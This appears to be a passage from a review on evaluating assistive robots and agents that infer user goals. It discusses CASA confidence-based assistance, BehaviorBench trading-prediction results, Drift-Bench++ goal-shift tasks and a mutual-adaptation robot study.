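If the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals, as the sponge was in the earlier example, the robot cannot infer it but can still become almost certain of a wrong goal. Suppose the user's movements would have a probability of 0.001 if the user wanted the box and 0.00001 if the user wanted the bottle. Neither goal explains the movements well, but if both start with equal probability, the robot assigns the box a probability of about 0.99.

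Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, added a separate measure of how well each goal explains the user's movements. Their method, CASA, compares the user's path with the cheapest path to that goal. In its simplest form, the measure is:

confidence = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × extra cost of the user's path)

The user's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence in the most probable goal, capped at 100%. After 10 steps in three dimensions, an extra cost of 3 gives a confidence of 30 / 6 = 5, so the user keeps 20% of the control. An extra cost of 30 gives a confidence of 0.5, so the user has full control.

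Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm in three tasks. They moved the arm to a place on the robot's list in the known-goal task and to a place not on the list in the unknown-goal task. In the unknown-skill task, they poured out a cup, which the robot had not learned to do. They worked without help, with CASA, and with the older blending method, in which help depends on the distance to the predicted goal.

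With the known goal, CASA did about as well as blending, and both required less effort than unaided control. In the two unknown tasks, blending pulled people towards a listed goal. CASA left them in control, so they needed significantly fewer key presses than with blending and stayed closer to the intended path, with almost the same results as unaided control. After five demonstrations of each new task, CASA could assist with it too, which reduced effort in both.

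Measuring only movement efficiency would have hidden the problem in the pouring task. Blending produced the most efficient movements, apparently because it carried the arm smoothly to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring.

When an assistant helps confidently but its list omits the user's goal, the failure begins with an inference error, as with the incomplete object list in the VOSA study. However, CASA also ranked a wrong goal first in the unknown tasks and did little harm, because it gave that goal no control. Comparing CASA with blending can't show that the action rule alone caused the harm, since CASA also calculates something that blending does not. Whether the failure counts as an inference error or an interaction-design error reasonably depends on what the assistant calculated. The action rule was at fault if the assistant had a measure showing that no listed goal fitted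 and still helped at full strength. Without such a measure, its inference could not represent the possibility that the user wanted something else.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling the assistant only that the user's goal is not on its list. Suppose a task takes 40 seconds with ordinary help, 25 seconds when the assistant receives this warning, and 15 seconds when it receives the true goal. Ordinary help is then 25 seconds slower than help with the true goal. Failing to recognise that the list is incomplete accounts for 15 of those seconds, and not knowing the goal accounts for the other 10.

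Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that, on CASA's measure, a very erratic user with a listed goal can look like someone with a new goal. This matters for the sip-and-puff user, because CASA would then withdraw its help from a person who may need it more than most.

### When the evidence cannot settle the goal

An assistant can make the best possible use of its evidence and still be wrong. Suppose 70% of people who behave in a certain way want the box and 30% want the bottle, and nothing else distinguishes them. The best guess is the box, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Each wrong guess counts as an inference error, even though no method could do better without more evidence.

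To see how much of a shortfall is of this kind, researchers need to know whether the information was absent or was in a form that the assistant could not use well. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, using public records from Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcomes of events. For each of 2,000 accounts, language models received the account's history in one of three forms. They had to predict which side of a question the account would finally favour, and whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

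| Form of the history | Final side predicted correctly | Purchase or sale predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recent decisions | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| Written profile of the account | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Evidence retrieved from other accounts | 71.0% | 68.9% |

Without any history, accuracy was about 53% on both tasks. The profile was the best form of history for predicting the final side, while recent decisions were best for predicting the next trade. GPT-5.4 predicted the next trade correctly 6.3 percentage points more often with recent decisions than with a profile. In at least that share of cases, the account's history contained useful information that the profile did not convey.

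Most errors, however, occurred with every form of history. In some of these cases, the necessary information was probably absent. Yang and colleagues note that the size of a trade can depend on fees or on the trader's other holdings, which the records do not fully show. But a shared error does not prove that the information was absent, because a better model might find a pattern that all the tested models missed.

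The study has no assistant that acts on the predictions, and an account may belong to several people or to a trading program. Its method would still be useful for testing assistants. Alongside the known-goal condition, experimenters could include the best predictor they can find that uses the same evidence as the assistant. If the assistant identifies the goal in 60% of trials and the best predictor in 70%, better inference could recover at least 10 of the 40 percentage points separating the assistant from perfect accuracy. The other 30 may require new evidence.

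The assistant can often get new evidence by asking, and whether it should ask is an interaction-design question. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds and always reveals the goal, while a wrong guess wastes 30 seconds. With a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 0.3 × 30 = 9 seconds on average, so the assistant should ask. With a 10% chance, it wastes only 3 seconds on average, so the assistant should guess. An assistant that correctly estimates the 30% risk but guesses anyway makes an interaction-design error.

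### When a question changes the goal

Asking a question can also change what the user wants. A shopper asked "Do you mind what it's made of?" may realise for the first time that they care about the material. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in Drift-Bench++, a set of simulated shopping and customer-service tasks.

The simulated user begins with an unclear or mistaken request and has limited patience, which the agent uses up by asking questions or proposing wrong answers. The user's goal can change on a schedule or in response to a question. When a question is about something the user might reconsider, the user answers according to the old goal and may then adopt a new one without saying so, so an answer that was true when given may immediately be out of date. In one example, a shopper answers an agent's questions about the colour of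 hair extensions and the maximum price, then silently adds a requirement for quality materials.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents remain "far from oracle performance", but their main comparison does not include an agent that receives the user's current goal. The closest reference is the same set of tasks with all goal changes switched off. The table shows average success scores for three agents that used the same language model, first with a fixed goal and then with a changing one.

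| Agent | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61.6 → 52.5 | 73.4 → 49.9 | 56.9 → 46.6 |
| Asks when unsure | 62.5 → 54.8 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 |
| Also learns from earlier tasks | 62.7 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

Changing goals lowered every score. The largest drop, 23.5 points, was for the agent that never asked questions about retail orders, so questions could not have triggered any of the changes it faced. The two agents that asked questions lost fewer points, so in these tasks the benefits of asking outweighed any harm.

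Switching off goal changes removes both the scheduled ones and those that questions trigger, so the comparison does not show how much harm the questions did. The simulated user in these runs had a 60% chance of changing goals at a scheduled point and only a 20% chance after a relevant question, so most of the changes were probably scheduled. A third condition with only scheduled changes would isolate the effect of the questions.

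A known-goal condition is hard to define when the agent's question changes the user's goal. If the experimenter gives the agent the original goal, the agent may finish the wrong task. If the experimenter gives it the final goal at the start, the agent has information that even the user does not yet have. It would then have no reason to ask the question that prompted the change, so the user might never adopt the final goal.

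The best remedy is to record the user's goal at every step and judge each action by the goal at that moment. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with failed final answers. When a change of goal had altered the correct answer, they checked whether the agent's answer would have been right before the change. For the agent that asked when unsure, 72.0% of these failures in retail service were correct answers to the old goal, compared with 8.4% in the online shop.

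This check is possible because a program stores the simulated user's goal. Real people may not notice that their goal has changed, and asking them at every step could prompt further changes. A change is also not necessarily bad. If the shopper is happier with better materials, the question that led to the new requirement was a good one, even if it made the agent's estimate wrong.

### When the robot tries to change the user's mind

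A robot may also have a reason to resist the user's choice. Suppose a user steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but the robot has information that this bottle is too heavy to lift safely. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presents a robot that tries to lead the user to the better bottle and gives in if the user insists.

The robot estimates both the user's current goal and the user's adaptability, the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal after seeing which way the robot is heading. In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. If later rewards are not discounted, three such steps subtract 0.96 points, slightly less than the one point gained from the better bottle. Four steps subtract 1.28, so the robot should give in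 if it expects the user to resist for that long.

Fifty-one people used a joystick-driven robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then designated the other as the better choice. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that followed the user's preference, and a third with one that always went for the better bottle. Over three trials, 12 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot switched bottles at least once, compared with 2 of the 17 whose robot followed their preference. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went for the better bottle, and their trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the one that followed the user's preference.

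When the adaptive robot first moves to the right, the user still wants the left bottle. If that choice is the user's goal, the robot is acting against a goal it may have estimated correctly, which would be an interaction-design error if the user disliked it. But if the goal is the user's final choice, the robot was moving toward the correct goal before the user had adopted it. The user's real aim may also be to clear the table without dropping anything, in which case the left bottle was always a poor way to achieve it.

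Researchers can address this by recording what the user wants before and after the trial and reporting how often the robot's behaviour matched each. They also need a robot that simply follows the user, as in this study, to find out how often people change their minds without being pushed. Giving the robot the user's initial choice would not resolve the problem, because the robot might still try to change that choice.

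The result may overstate how readily people give way when they care about the choice. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, so participants probably had little reason to prefer one. The researchers had also told both groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their commands. That warning can't explain the difference between the groups, but it may have made participants who worked with the adaptive robot more willing to switch.

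### Does a joint design have separable parts?

A broader objection is that some assistants have no separate inference and action stages to blame for an error. The adaptive robot's move to the right brings it closer to the better bottle and may also persuade the user, whose response shows how adaptable they are. A single plan takes all of this into account, so it makes little sense to ask whether the move belongs to inference or interaction design.

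The usual labels can fail in a simpler example with a robot arm. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the box or the bottle. Going straight to the right object takes 8 seconds, and going to the wrong one first takes 16, so a robot that picks one at random averages 12 seconds. Another robot moves towards the box for one second and watches whether the user resists. This takes 8 seconds in total if the user wants the box and 10 if the user wants the bottle, an average of 9.

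The second robot is faster, but half of its trials begin with a movement towards the wrong object. A person coding those trials would probably record an inference error, even though the robot never rated the box as the more likely goal. It moved to find out which object was the goal, which the all-goals robot described earlier never does.

The objection is stronger for a system that learns inference and action together. Its internal signals may not correspond to the probability of any goal, so an experimenter may have nowhere to insert the true goal. Even if the experimenter finds a place, the system may respond badly because its training never included certainty about the goal.

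Substitution measures how much a particular change would improve the result. That quantity exists however the system works inside, so the method can be used without deciding which kind of error is to blame. In the example, both robots would take 8 seconds if they knew the goal. Perfect knowledge would therefore save 4 seconds for the robot that picks at random and 1 second for the one that tests the user's reaction. Better inference could save the second robot very little time, although this does not prove that it infers goals well.

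Nikolaidis and colleagues show that researchers can also make substitutions within a joint design. Fixing adaptability at 0 and making both bottles equally valuable turns their model into the robot that follows the user. Fixing adaptability at 1 turns it into the robot that always goes for the better bottle. People can use both robots, so the researchers can measure what the adaptive version adds. But the first substitution changes two settings at once, so they can't attribute the difference between 12 of 16 people switching and 2 of 17 to either setting alone.

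Measurements can still be informative when a joint design has no faulty part to find. If a system has no place to insert the true goal, experimenters can have the user state it at the start and compare the results with and without that statement. If the system was trained only on uncertain goals, they can also retrain it with the goal known and report both results. The original system's result shows what it would gain from knowing the goal, and the retrained system's result shows what a system designed to use that information could achieve.
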